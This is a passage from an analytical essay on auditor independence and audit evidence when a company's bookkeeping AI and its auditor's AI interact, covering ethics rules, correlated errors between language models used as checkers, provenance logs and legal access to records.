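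A firm cannot avoid the prohibition by selling a standard product, because the code also covers licences and resale. It cannot avoid it by installing another developer's product either, because under the code, implementing accounting software can create a self-review threat whether or not the firm developed it. The prohibition can also cover indirect sales. If the firm licensed its bookkeeping agent to an outsourcing company that used it to keep the pump maker's books, the firm would be providing an indirect service to its own audit client.

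The rules are less strict if the pump maker is private. The firm could supply the system if safeguards, such as keeping the consultants off the audit, reduced the self-review threat enough. A competent person at the pump maker would have to make the decisions about the system, and the company would have to evaluate the results and take responsibility for the data. But the code bars firms from hosting an audit client's data or operating, maintaining or monitoring its IT systems, whatever the client's size. Since AI products usually run on the seller's servers and need constant updates, an audit firm would find it hard to sell one to an audit client on the usual terms.

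The SEC's rule leads to the same result for US-listed companies. An audit firm may not design or implement a client's system that aggregates the data underlying the financial statements or generates information significant to them. The rule exempts systems whose results the audit will not test, but an AI that posts sales is very unlikely to qualify.

What counts as designing a system is less clear when a company assembles its own agents on a general platform. The audit firm might supply only written instructions on revenue accounting, which the pump maker's staff paste into their agent. If the instructions include a rule for when maintenance is a separate promise, they contain an accounting judgment that the audit team would later have to evaluate. On a plain reading of the code's two questions, that is a self-review threat, even though the instructions look more like training material than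 software.

### If the client uses the auditor's own tool

Audit firms have tools that many finance departments would like to use. Suppose the firm gives the pump maker access to the program its auditors use to scan the ledger for unusual entries. The FRC's guidance directly addresses this arrangement and does not ban it, so the firm has to assess the threats to its independence.

The threat to independence depends largely on how often the company uses the tool and what for. The threat is small if the finance director looks at the results once, after the auditors have finished. But if staff run the scan every night and correct whatever it flags, the tool has become one of the company's internal controls, and auditors who test those controls will be testing their own firm's product. APESB and IESBA warn that when a client relies on frequent services or insights from its auditor to make decisions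 or carry out controls, the firm may be assuming management responsibility or creating a self-review threat. Either would rule out the arrangement for a listed client.

The firm also may not host the client's records, though it may receive and keep the data it needs for the audit and could reasonably show the client charts based on them. A portal that displays audit results is therefore much safer than a workspace in which the pump maker's staff prepare their reconciliations.

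Sharing the tool with the client can also weaken the audit, even if the firm passes every independence test. A client employee who can run the auditor's scan in advance can keep altering a false entry until the scan no longer flags it. This is why auditing standards require auditors to be somewhat unpredictable in their choice of tests.

### If the audit AI advises on books it will later test

Auditors have always told clients about errors and proposed corrections. If the audit AI finds that the client AI misread the maintenance clause in 1,000 contracts, the auditor has to tell the client and may propose an entry that moves $23 million from revenue to liabilities. The IESBA code allows a firm to advise a client on matters that come up during the audit, as long as the firm doesn't take over management's decisions.

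AI makes it practical to give this advice all year. An audit AI with a live connection to the ledger could review the client AI's postings each week and send back corrections. By December the auditors would be testing books that their own system had helped to write, and the firm would be close to providing a bookkeeping service, which Rule 2-01 forbids for listed clients. Firms may not notice when they start doing this. Accounting Today's *New technology means new ethical dilemmas for accountants* quotes one regulator's concern about "scope creep", in which a firm gives a client increasingly detailed insights over several years and takes on management responsibility without realising it. IESBA asked stakeholders where technology made this most likely and found that insights from data analytics performed during the audit were one of four main risk areas.

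When both sides use AI agents, a problem arises that the rules don't directly address. The audit firm must be satisfied that the client's management makes the judgments and decisions that are its responsibility. Suppose the audit AI proposes a correction, and the client's AI accepts and posts it within seconds. The company has then accepted the advice without any manager considering it. For IT services, the code requires the client to make such decisions through a competent individual. It would be odd to demand less when the decision concerns the accounts themselves. A careful firm would therefore insist that a named person at the pump maker approve the corrections, even if the company's own procedures let its AI accept them.

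### If the AI vendor is an audit client of the firm

The largest audit firms audit many technology companies and also buy AI from them. A firm could therefore end up auditing the developer of the language model that its audit AI runs on.

An audit firm may usually buy a model from a developer it audits, as any other customer would. The SEC's Rule 2-01 bars all direct business relationships between a firm and an audit client, and any material indirect ones, but exempts a firm that acts as a consumer in the ordinary course of business. The IESBA code also accepts normal purchases at arm's length, and prohibits close business relationships unless they are insignificant and any financial interest is immaterial. Building an audit product with the developer and sharing the revenue would break the SEC's rule and very probably the code.

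Many arrangements fall between a purchase and a partnership. The developer might give the firm a large discount, early access to new models or a team of engineers, or announce it as a showcase customer. The rules set no numerical threshold for when such terms stop being ordinary. The firm's dependence on the developer matters too. The partner who audits the developer knows that a falling-out would seriously harm a firm that has built its whole audit platform on the developer's model.

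The pump maker may also use the vendor's AI to keep its books. Firms commonly audit both a supplier and its customer, and nothing prevents this. But if the audit team at the pump maker finds a defect in the client AI that could affect thousands of other companies, the vendor might owe refunds or damages. These would affect the vendor's accounts, which the same firm audits, and the vendor may be a much more valuable client than the pump maker. The firm has to treat this as a possible self-interest threat.

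The code's confidentiality rules also restrict how firms use and disclose information from their clients, so the team that audits the vendor may already know of the defect but be unable to tell its colleagues who audit the pump maker.

### If both sides license the same model

In the remaining case, nobody has an obvious conflict of interest. The client AI and the audit AI run on the same language model, but the firm doesn't audit the model's developer, and neither the firm nor the pump maker has a stake in that developer.

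The independence rules permit the firm to use the same model as its client. The IESBA code, Rule 2-01 and the UK Ethical Standard do not list a shared model as a threat. The threats they list come from the firm's own interests, relationships and work, and buying from the same supplier as the client does not by itself create any of them. This would change if the firm had resold the model to the pump maker or recommended it for a commission.

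The argument for rules that treat a shared model as a threat starts from the reason for the self-review rule. People tend to find their own earlier judgments convincing, and a model that has misread a clause is likely to misread it again. KPMG's worry about a company whose preparing and approving agents share a model applies equally when the approving agent belongs to the auditor. Sharing a model could also harm the appearance of independence, because an investor who learned that one model had both written and checked the entries might reasonably doubt the check.

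A shared model can also create a conflict of interest. Suppose the auditors at the pump maker discover that the client AI's mistake comes from the underlying model. Their own audit AI may then have passed the same mistake at many other clients, and the audit firm might have to reopen finished audits. The audit firm would have a financial reason to blame the pump maker's settings and stop investigating.

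On the other side, IESBA defines self-review in terms of work by people within the firm, and no one at the firm made the pump maker's entries. Auditors and their clients have always shared sources of error. They study the same textbooks and use the same spreadsheet software, and many finance directors trained at audit firms. Regulators have never considered this a breach of independence. A ban would also be hard to apply. A handful of developers make the leading models, so a client could disqualify its auditor mid-year by switching models. Software suppliers sometimes change the model inside a product, so a breach could occur without either side knowing.

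Opponents of a new rule can also argue that other rules already deal with bad tools. The FRC treats the risks of generative and agentic AI, including deficient outputs, as risks to audit quality. On this view, an error shared by both AIs is a reason to doubt the evidence and seek better evidence. IESBA's *Technology Working Group Phase 2 Report* concluded that the code still applied to new technology, with few exceptions. However, the group gathered its facts in 2021 and 2022, before companies could have language-model agents keep their books.

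Relying on quality rules works only if firms check their tools. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2025) describes an FRC review of how audit firms approve automated tools. The FRC found good practice but also noted shortcomings, including a need for firms to continually monitor how the tools affect audit quality. A firm that doesn't measure this is unlikely to notice if its audit AI misses the same errors as its clients' AI.

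The case against a ban is stronger, because a firm with no stake in the model can be impartial and still miss the error. The firm's reluctance to discover a flaw in its own audit AI, however, is an ordinary self-interest threat, and the IESBA code already requires firms to identify and address such threats even where no specific rule mentions them. To do that, the firm has to know which model its client uses, but the independence rules do not expressly require it to ask. The pump maker's audit committee could ask both the finance director and the audit firm which model each uses before it appoints the auditor.

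## Shared errors when both sides use similar models

Suppose the audit committee learns that the pump maker and its audit firm use the same language model. Even if the firm has no conflict of interest, the value of its check depends on how often the two systems get the same entries wrong.

### The chance that both AIs are wrong

Let x stand for one entry in the ledger. Then c(x) is the chance that the client AI gets the entry wrong, and a(x) is the chance that the audit AI would err on it too and let the mistake pass. Both chances vary, because an invoice for a single pump is easier to book than a contract with maintenance in the price. E[c] and E[a] are their averages over the whole ledger. If the two AIs err independently of each other on any given entry, the chance that both err on an entry picked at random is:

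E[c] × E[a] + Cov(c, a)

Multiplying the two error rates gives only E[c] × E[a], which leaves out the covariance, Cov(c, a). The covariance measures whether the two AIs' chances of error rise and fall together from entry to entry. It is positive if the audit AI tends to have a higher chance of error on the entries where the client AI does.

The theory comes from N-version programming, a method in which engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and putting the programs' outputs to a vote. In the 1980s Eckhardt and Lee showed that if some inputs are harder than others, such programs will fail together more often than the product of their failure rates, even if the teams never communicate. They treated all the programs as products of one process, which makes c(x) and a(x) the same function. The covariance is then a variance, which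 is never negative. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to programs from different processes, which may have trouble with different inputs, so the covariance can be zero or even negative. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), shared failures occur in practice because programmers with the same training or reference books tend to misread an ambiguous specification in the same way.

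The covariance can be far larger than the product. For example, suppose 95% of the entries in a ledger of 1,000,000 are easy and 5% are hard, and each AI errs on 0.1% of the easy entries and 40% of the hard ones. The client AI then makes 950 errors on easy entries and 20,000 on hard ones, for an average error rate of 2.095%. The audit AI has the same average, so multiplying the two rates gives 2.095% × 2.095% × 1,000,000, or about 439 uncaught errors. But about 8,000 errors actually go uncaught, because nearly all of the client AI's errors are on hard entries, where the audit AI misses 40% of them.

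The table compares this audit AI with two others. One has trouble with the same entries but errs on only 10% of them. The other is no more accurate than the client AI, but it has trouble with a different 5% of the ledger.

| Audit AI | Average error rate | Uncaught errors predicted by multiplying | Actual uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hard entries, errs on 40% of them | 2.095% | 439 | 8,001 |
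| Same hard entries, errs on 10% of them | 0.595% | 125 | 2,001 |
| Different hard entries, errs on 40% of them | 2.095% | 439 | 41 |

A much more accurate audit AI removes three quarters of the uncaught errors, while an equally fallible one with different weaknesses removes nearly all of them. Real systems are unlikely to have such separate weaknesses, since a badly drafted clause is harder for any reader. Still, a firm that chooses its audit AI by average accuracy alone ignores how much the two systems' errors overlap, which is the larger term in the formula.

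The example also overstates how many errors an audit AI would catch if it ran on the client's own model, because it gives the audit AI an independent 60% chance of getting each hard entry right. If the model misreads a particular maintenance clause every time, c(x) and a(x) are both 1 for that contract, and a second reading won't catch the error. In the extreme case, the model gives both sides the same answer for every entry, and the audit AI misses all 20,950 errors.

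### The audit risk model

Auditors multiply risks too. The standard audit risk model is:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's internal controls fail to prevent or catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests also miss it. The auditor assesses the first two, then plans enough testing to reduce detection risk to the required level. Many auditors use ratings such as "high" and "low" instead of percentages, but the reasoning is the same.

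Suppose the pump maker's auditor wants an audit risk of at most 5% for revenue. The contracts are tricky, so the auditor sets inherent risk at 100%. An approving agent at the pump maker reviews every entry, so the auditor sets control risk at 25%. The tests can then have a detection risk of up to 20%, because 100% × 25% × 20% is 5%. The audit firm has tried its AI on contracts with planted errors, and the AI missed 20% of the errors, which seems just good enough.

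The multiplication is valid only if detection risk means the chance of missing a misstatement that has already got past the controls. The firm's 20% miss rate was accurate, but it measured the chance of missing planted errors of every kind. If the approving agent and the audit AI run on the same model, the approving agent has already removed most of the errors that this model can recognise. If the audit AI misses 80% of the remaining errors, audit risk is 100% × 25% × 80%, or 20%, four times the target.

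Adding more reviewers of the same kind makes multiplying their average error rates even more misleading. Suppose the million-entry ledger also has an approving agent, with the same error rates as the other two AIs. Multiplying the three averages gives an estimate of nine uncaught errors, but the true figure is 3,200.

### Separate authors, same mistakes

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and could not discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on one million more and compared its output with that of a heavily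 tested reference program.

The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more versions failed on 1,255 cases, while the published test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. Programmers at both universities made the same mistakes. For instance, more than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 180 degrees or zero. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor grasp of geometry, not the specification.

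Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it. They pointed out that they had examined only one aspect of the method, statistical independence, and had never concluded that extra versions are useless. The lesson for auditors is similarly limited: a second opinion protects against error less than multiplying the two error rates would suggest, but it may still be worth having.

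Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entrance test. On the million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against an expected 115. Changing the language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same cases. Many programs made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They used the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

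Ron and colleagues also had the programs vote in every possible group of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. Voting helped most against programs with unusual faults. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times. A vote can't remove a mistake that two of the three programs share. An auditor could therefore expect a second AI to catch the client AI's unusual errors more reliably than its standard misunderstandings, which are the ones that can recur in 1,000 contracts.

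### How alike different models are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models give the same wrong answer, using existing results from two public leaderboards with multiple-choice questions. On one, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

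An auditor should worry about both AIs making the same mistake, because only then does a wrong figure pass the check. If the audit AI works out the pump contract's revenue for itself and gets a different wrong figure, it will still report a mismatch, and someone will look into it. Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate somewhat how often models make the same mistake, because their writers include tempting wrong options. But accounting also has tempting wrong options, such as treating paid maintenance as an ordinary warranty.

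Choosing a model from another company would have helped only a little in these data. On the larger leaderboard, unrelated models of average accuracy already agreed on their errors about 40% of the time. Sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points more. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even across companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it shared the mistake, so it gave too much credit to less accurate models. It gave too little credit to models more accurate than itself. A weak audit AI might therefore flag a better client AI's correct entries and pass its wrong ones.

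Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity between models with a score that allows for the agreement two accurate models would reach by chance. The score subtracts chance agreement from observed agreement and divides the result by one minus chance agreement, so zero means that two models agree no more than independent models would. Nine models then judged other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models similar to itself, including models from other developers, and the effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

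Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. If this continues, better AI on both sides of an audit would mean fewer errors in total, but the audit AI would miss a larger share of them. Later evidence is mixed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. The stronger models had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones, but even the least similar pair failed together more often than chance predicts.

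*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested strong models on a task closer to auditing, checking the work of AI agents against lists of requirements, and found fairly little overlap in their mistakes. The overlap among GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. These figures should be compared with the overlap expected by chance, which depends on how often each model errs. If two independent checkers each got 20% of items wrong, both would be wrong on about 11% of the items that either got wrong. The models also differed in strictness, with GPT-5.4 often treating optional conditions in the coding tasks as requirements. A firm can therefore find models with different weaknesses, but it has to test for them, because choosing a different brand does not guarantee them.

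Shared errors may be most serious in estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Accounts contain many forecasts, such as the share of customers who won't pay, and auditors often test them by making their own estimates. If the client's AI and the auditor's AI both predict that 2% of customers will default, their agreement supports the figure much less than agreement between two people would.

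### Whether a model goes easy on its own work

Besides shared mistakes, researchers have looked for a tendency of models to favour their own output, which they call self-preference.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so that a model with better answers would not appear biased just for ranking them highly. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The effect was about as strong without scoring criteria, and slightly weaker when the models were shown who had written each answer. Some models gave their own answers lower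 scores than the other judges did but still ranked them higher.

Not everyone agrees that the bias is real. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early tests didn't separate it from answer quality, since a strong model is often right to prefer its own answer. Ansari and colleagues' method avoids that problem, but their review by human doctors is unfinished, so it is unclear how often the models favoured wrong answers. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task in which writing style plays no part. Self-preference disappeared when the models didn't know whose work they were judging. When the researchers labelled a choice as the model's own, the model scored it higher, regardless of who had made it.

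Much of the bias plausibly comes from style. If so, it should matter less for a ledger entry, which is mostly codes and amounts, than for a memo defending an impairment estimate. Hiding the author's name from the audit AI is easy but would not disguise a familiar style. Explicit criteria don't seem to solve the problem either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports self-preference even when models grade against a fixed list of criteria, and familiar wording explains only part of it.

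Auditors mainly need to know whether a model accepts its own wrong answers. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage*. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, then checked their answers in a fresh session. On average, they accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Each model also judged the wrong answers of all six without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for lenient judges and especially convincing errors, the researchers found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had produced it.

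Having the models solve a problem again without seeing their first answer, as auditors do when they redo a calculation, often failed to expose errors. In 79% of the cases where the first answer was wrong, the models made the same error again or one compatible with it. These models are much weaker than those that audit firms would use, and reading a scan differs from reading a contract, so the 71% is a poor guide to accounting. But the finding that models repeat their own errors agrees with the results from programming.

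### What reduces the covariance

The FRC is more optimistic about using several models. Its March 2026 guidance recommends having one language model review another's work, because different models may have different capabilities and biases. It says even the same model can give a meaningful review if prompted with different priorities and objectives. This advice concerns components inside an audit firm's own tool, not a client AI and an audit AI. But an audit firm that uses the same model as its client might well argue, by the same reasoning, that its own prompts make the check independent.

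The evidence for relying on different prompts is weak. Nogueira and colleagues tried three prompts: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. The choice of prompt barely changed which tests the programs failed, while the choice of model had a clear effect. Voting among three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 44% for three programs from different models. However, all three prompts were for writing a program, whereas the FRC has in mind prompts for criticising one.

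Jin and colleagues offer some support for a more careful version of the FRC's claim. They had the model identify the one visible detail that would settle whether its answer or a rival was right. In a fresh session, the model then examined the image for that detail without seeing either answer, and what it observed decided the verdict. The rate of wrong acceptances was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that only hid the answer. For the pump contract, the audit AI would determine whether the manufacturer must do anything in the two years after delivery besides repair defects, rather than whether the entry is correct. An ordinary program would then compare its answer with the entry. Changing the question like this is more promising than changing the model's instructions about tone or role.

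Using a model from another family helps more reliably. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much accuracy improved from keeping only the answers that a checker accepted. Accuracy improved most when the checker came from a different family and least when a model checked its own answers. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps because they already check their work while solving the problem.

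A firm should look for a checker that is at least as strong as the client AI as well as different from it. According to *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), whether or not two models share weaknesses, a fixed checker misses more errors when the model it checks is stronger, because the remaining errors are subtler. In the million-entry ledger, a cheap audit AI from another company that erred on 60% of the hard entries would leave 12,000 errors uncaught, more than the 8,000 left by a model as capable as the client AI.

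The benefit also depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found that checking worked best for mathematics and logic, where it can be easier than solving, and less well for factual knowledge, where the checker needs to know what the solver knew. Recalculating the split between $96,000 and $24,000 is a mathematical task. Deciding whether the maintenance is a separate promise requires knowledge of IFRS 15, and checking that decision requires the same knowledge, so a second model helps least with this judgment, even though it is the most important one.

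Fixed rules make different errors from language models. The FRC recommends using rule-based checks alongside language models, such as checking that a figure falls within a plausible range or that the output cites its sources. For the pump maker, a simple program could search every sales contract for words such as "maintenance" and "service" and flag any match for which the ledger shows no liability for future work. It would raise many false alarms and miss a contract that calls the work "annual inspection". But whether a contract contains a keyword has little to do with how hard its clauses are for a language model, so the covariance should be small.

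Suppose the rule misses 30% of the errors, regardless of difficulty. Adding it to the first audit AI would cut the uncaught errors from 8,000 to 2,400, almost as few as the far more accurate audit AI missed alone. A crude check can therefore be worth adding to a sophisticated one. The FRC's reasoning allows for this, since it accepts a higher risk of deficient output from an AI tool if the overall audit risk is still lower than with the alternatives. However, the rule must search the original contracts, because it will find nothing in a client AI's summary that leaves out the maintenance clause.

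Different evidence can reduce the covariance between the two AIs' errors even when both sides use the same model. An audit AI that rereads the contract faces the same ambiguous clause as the client AI. If it reads the service department's schedule, it may find visits to the utility planned for the next 23 months, which are hard to reconcile with an ordinary warranty. The schedule is easy to understand and helps the audit AI interpret the clause. This works only if the client AI did not write the schedule, and evidence from outside the company is even safer.

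Different evidence and fixed rules deserve priority among these remedies because they don't depend on two language models having different weaknesses. A strong model from another family is a useful addition. A new prompt for the same model is the weakest option unless it directs the model to a specific fact. This ranking is based on studies of programming, medicine, forecasting and general knowledge, none of which used a company's accounts.

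An audit firm could measure shared errors itself by running its own model and the client's on contracts whose correct accounting treatment experts have agreed on, and counting the cases where both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) provides a suitable measure: among comparisons where at least one model is wrong, the share where both give the same wrong answer. Each model answers every question five times, so the result allows for random variation. To run this test, the firm would need to know the client's model, version and instructions, and it would have to repeat the test whenever either side changed any of these.

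## What the auditor must be able to see inside the client's AI system

An audit firm that knows which model the client uses can test for errors that the client's AI and its own AI tend to share. To check a particular entry, the firm also needs to know what information the client's AI read and how it used that information. An auditor can ask a bookkeeper in March why she made an entry in January, but a client's AI can't answer that question reliably, so the auditor depends on what the client's systems stored at the time.

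### The layers of access

| Layer | What it contains | What the audit AI can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Full ledger | Every journal entry, with its date, accounts, amount and user | Whether the entries add up to the financial statements and fit earlier months |
| Original source documents | Contracts, invoices, delivery records and emails | Whether an entry agrees with the documents |
| Provenance record | The stored inputs, instructions, model version, output and approvals behind one AI-made entry | What the client AI had in front of it, and who accepted the result |
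| Version history | Each version of the model and its instructions, with the dates of change | Which other entries a faulty version may have affected |
| Permissions and overrides | Who could post entries or change settings, and who overrode a check | Whether anyone bypassed the company's procedures |

The audit AI needs the original documents as well as the data the client AI extracted from them. In the castings case, the extracted data would show a delivery of 600, and only the warehouse's receipt would show 580.

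COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) recommends that a provenance record contain the prompt (the text given to the model), the inputs, outputs and source references, the model and configuration versions, and any confidence scores. COSO is a US group of five accounting and finance associations, and many companies follow its framework for internal control.

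How much evidence a company should keep depends on how far it relies on the AI. Under COSO's working definition, management relies on the AI if it approves a posting using only the AI's output, but not if an employee redoes the AI's matching, on all items or a sample, and documents the review. When management does rely on the AI, COSO expects the company to document the prompt, configuration and model version, and to keep enough evidence to support the control. EY observes that many organisations can control the final output but can't consistently produce evidence of how they reached it. That fits BDO's finding that only about half of finance leaders could substantiate all their AI-assisted outputs.

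### An accrual of $2.1 million

*When the Auditor Asks How Your AI Got That Number* (Whitmire, 2026) describes an imaginary audit of a company whose AI agent drafted a $2.1 million revenue accrual from contract data and earlier activity. The auditor asks for the exact prompt, the data and the original output. The financial controller has only a chat history that staff can edit without leaving a trace, so he can't prove that nobody changed it.

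Suppose the entry is in the accounts of the pump maker, which also services pumps at $1,500 a visit. It bills customers for these visits once a year, in June, and accrues the unbilled revenue each month. On the second working day of January, the client AI estimates that engineers made 1,400 visits in December and accrues $2.1 million.

With the ledger alone, the audit AI can confirm that the entry balances, uses sensible accounts, carries the right date and was approved under the controller's login. It can also confirm that the accruals for the previous three months were between $2.0 million and $2.2 million. Nothing about the entry looks unusual, but the ledger contains no evidence of how many visits took place.

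The audit AI can recalculate the accrual from the documents. The contracts confirm the price of $1,500 per visit, but the service department has only 1,300 signed visit sheets for December, worth $1.95 million. The accrual is $150,000 higher than the documents support. The audit AI can't yet tell whether the client AI overestimated the visits or the department lost 100 sheets.

The provenance record shows that engineers had uploaded only 1,150 sheets when the client AI drafted the entry. The AI's instructions were to use the average of the previous three months whenever sheets were missing, and that average was 1,400. The other 150 sheets arrived a week later, but nobody updated the accrual. The record also shows that the controller saw only a one-line summary before approving the entry. The version history shows that the company added the instruction about averages in October. The auditor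 searches the other provenance records, finds 60 more year-end accruals that used it, and can check them for the same error.

For this one entry, an auditor could have corrected the amount by counting the visit sheets, without any access to the AI. The provenance record becomes more valuable when the client AI has made too many entries to recalculate, or when no document settles the amount, as with an estimate of future warranty claims. It never replaces the documents. If an engineer invented a visit, the record would accurately show that the client AI read the visit sheet, but not that the sheet was false. To detect that, the auditor needs evidence from outside the client's systems, such as a customer's confirmation.

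### Missing entries and altered records

An entry that the client's AI failed to make has no provenance record. COSO gives the example of a company whose AI accrued expenses based on past invoice patterns. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the AI missed the change and did not record the monthly accrual. Staff caught the omission in their month-end variance analysis. An audit AI that examined only entries and their records would have found nothing wrong. To find such omissions, the audit AI has to start from the supplier contracts. It also helps if the company logs the runs in which its own AI decided no entry was necessary.

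The auditor also has to know whether anyone has altered the records. Whitmire argues that a record can't work as evidence if anyone could have edited it, even if nobody did. He was writing for FloQast, which sells accounting software, and his standard is stricter than it needs to be. Auditors often use editable spreadsheets after checking them against another source. But an editable chat history is weak support for a large entry if nothing else supports it.

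*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a log that systems can add events to but not remove them from, and that links technical details such as the model version to human approvals. A common way to make tampering with such a log detectable is to give each record a code calculated from its contents and the previous record's code. Changing an old record then changes every later code, so an auditor who noted the latest code in October can detect any later change to the records up to that date. The method can't show that a record was true or complete when the system wrote it.

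India already requires auditors to report on a similar record, the edit log in ordinary accounting software. According to the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India, the auditor must report whether the log operated all year for all transactions, whether anyone tampered with it, and whether the company preserved it. An edit log would show who changed the $2.1 million accrual and when, but the company would have to store the prompt and the visit sheets behind the accrual separately.

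### Why the AI's own explanation is not proof

If the auditor asks the client AI why it accrued $2.1 million, it might well answer that engineers made 1,400 visits in December at $1,500 each. The multiplication is right, but the client AI based the accrual on an average and never counted the visits.

A model asked in a new session to explain an entry has no memory of its earlier calculation, so it can only infer a likely reason from the entry and the records it receives. The FRC warns that a model coordinating an AI system may invent conclusions and attribute them to other parts of the system. An explanation the model wrote while drafting the entry is somewhat better evidence, because nobody tailored it to the auditor's question. It may still leave out whatever determined the figure.

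Logs of the system's actions are more reliable than the model's own description of them, because ordinary software records which files the system opened. In APEX-Accounting's law firm task, such a log would have shown that the model never opened the document on recovering costs. A log can't prove that the model used a file properly after opening it. The PCAOB's rule that staff answers are never sufficient evidence by themselves is a sensible minimum for AI explanations too. The auditor can use an explanation as a lead, and in this case the auditor would count the visits.

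### Why a second run may give a different figure

To redo the client AI's calculation, the auditor would need the model version, settings, instructions and documents as they were when the AI drafted the accrual. The supplier may have updated the model since then, and the documents change too. By March, the pump maker's system holds all 1,300 visit sheets, so the same model with the same instructions would probably calculate $1.95 million. Even if the company had kept everything unchanged, the model could give a different answer because its output is partly random.

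Running the client AI repeatedly on stored inputs shows how much its output varies, which helps the auditor test whether it works reliably. Because its output can vary between runs, a different result on a second run is not evidence that someone falsified the first. An entry can also be wrong when both results match, since a model can misread a contract the same way twice.

Some companies have the AI write a script once and run that script every month, so an auditor can rerun it and get the same figure. But Whitmire notes that the company needs a new script whenever its accounts or thresholds change, and the AI may write the new one with different logic. The auditor then has to see every version of the script and the dates when the company used each one.

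### The legal right to see the records

Section 499 of *Companies Act 2006, Part 16* (2006) entitles British auditors to see a company's books, accounts and vouchers at all times, in whatever form the company holds them. Auditors may also require information or explanations from officers, employees, and anyone "holding or accountable for" those records. The client's AI is none of these, so a person has to answer the auditor's questions on its behalf.

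The Act does not mention prompts or AI logs, and lawyers could argue either way whether they count as books or vouchers. Section 386 requires a company to keep records that "show and explain" its transactions, and the government's *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006) call "accounting records" a broad term with no specific definition. ICAEW's *Guidance for Directors on Accounting Records under the Companies Act 2006* (2011) treats a memorandum of an expected loss or liability as part of the accounting records if the company needs it to establish its financial position. A stored calculation of the $2.1 million accrual serves much the same purpose.

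However, ICAEW also advises that section 386 covers what a company must record, not the system or internal controls that produce the records. A standing instruction that governs thousands of entries looks more like part of the system than a record. On balance, the right to see books and vouchers probably covers the provenance record of an individual entry, but it is less certain that it covers the prompt library and version history.

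The auditor can demand the same material as "information", which makes the uncertainty less important. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives the auditor materially misleading information under section 499 commits an offence punishable by up to two years in prison, so a finance director who forwards the AI's explanation without checking it takes a risk. Failing to answer without delay is also an offence, unless providing the information was not reasonably practicable. The auditor can also ask a court to enforce the right to information.

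An auditor with a right of access to AI logs can use it only if the client has kept them. If the logs count as accounting records, a public company must preserve them for six years and a private company for three, along with any software needed to retrieve them. If they don't, the company may be free to delete them after a month. The law can be more explicit about access. For example, the Wales Audit Office tells the public bodies it audits that its auditors may access electronic files, IT systems and information held by third parties when they need them for an audit.

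In the US, access depends more on the terms of the engagement. The PCAOB's *AS 1301* (2012) requires the auditor to record those terms in an engagement letter. Under the standard's earlier number, *Auditing Standard No. 16*, the terms include management's responsibility to make "all financial records and relevant information" available. That wording is broad enough to cover prompts and logs, but an auditor who wants them would do better to name them in the letter and state how long the company must keep them. IAS Plus's summary of steps for applying COSO's paper advises management to coordinate with its auditors early, which for AI logs means before the financial year starts.

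### What a refusal does to the opinion

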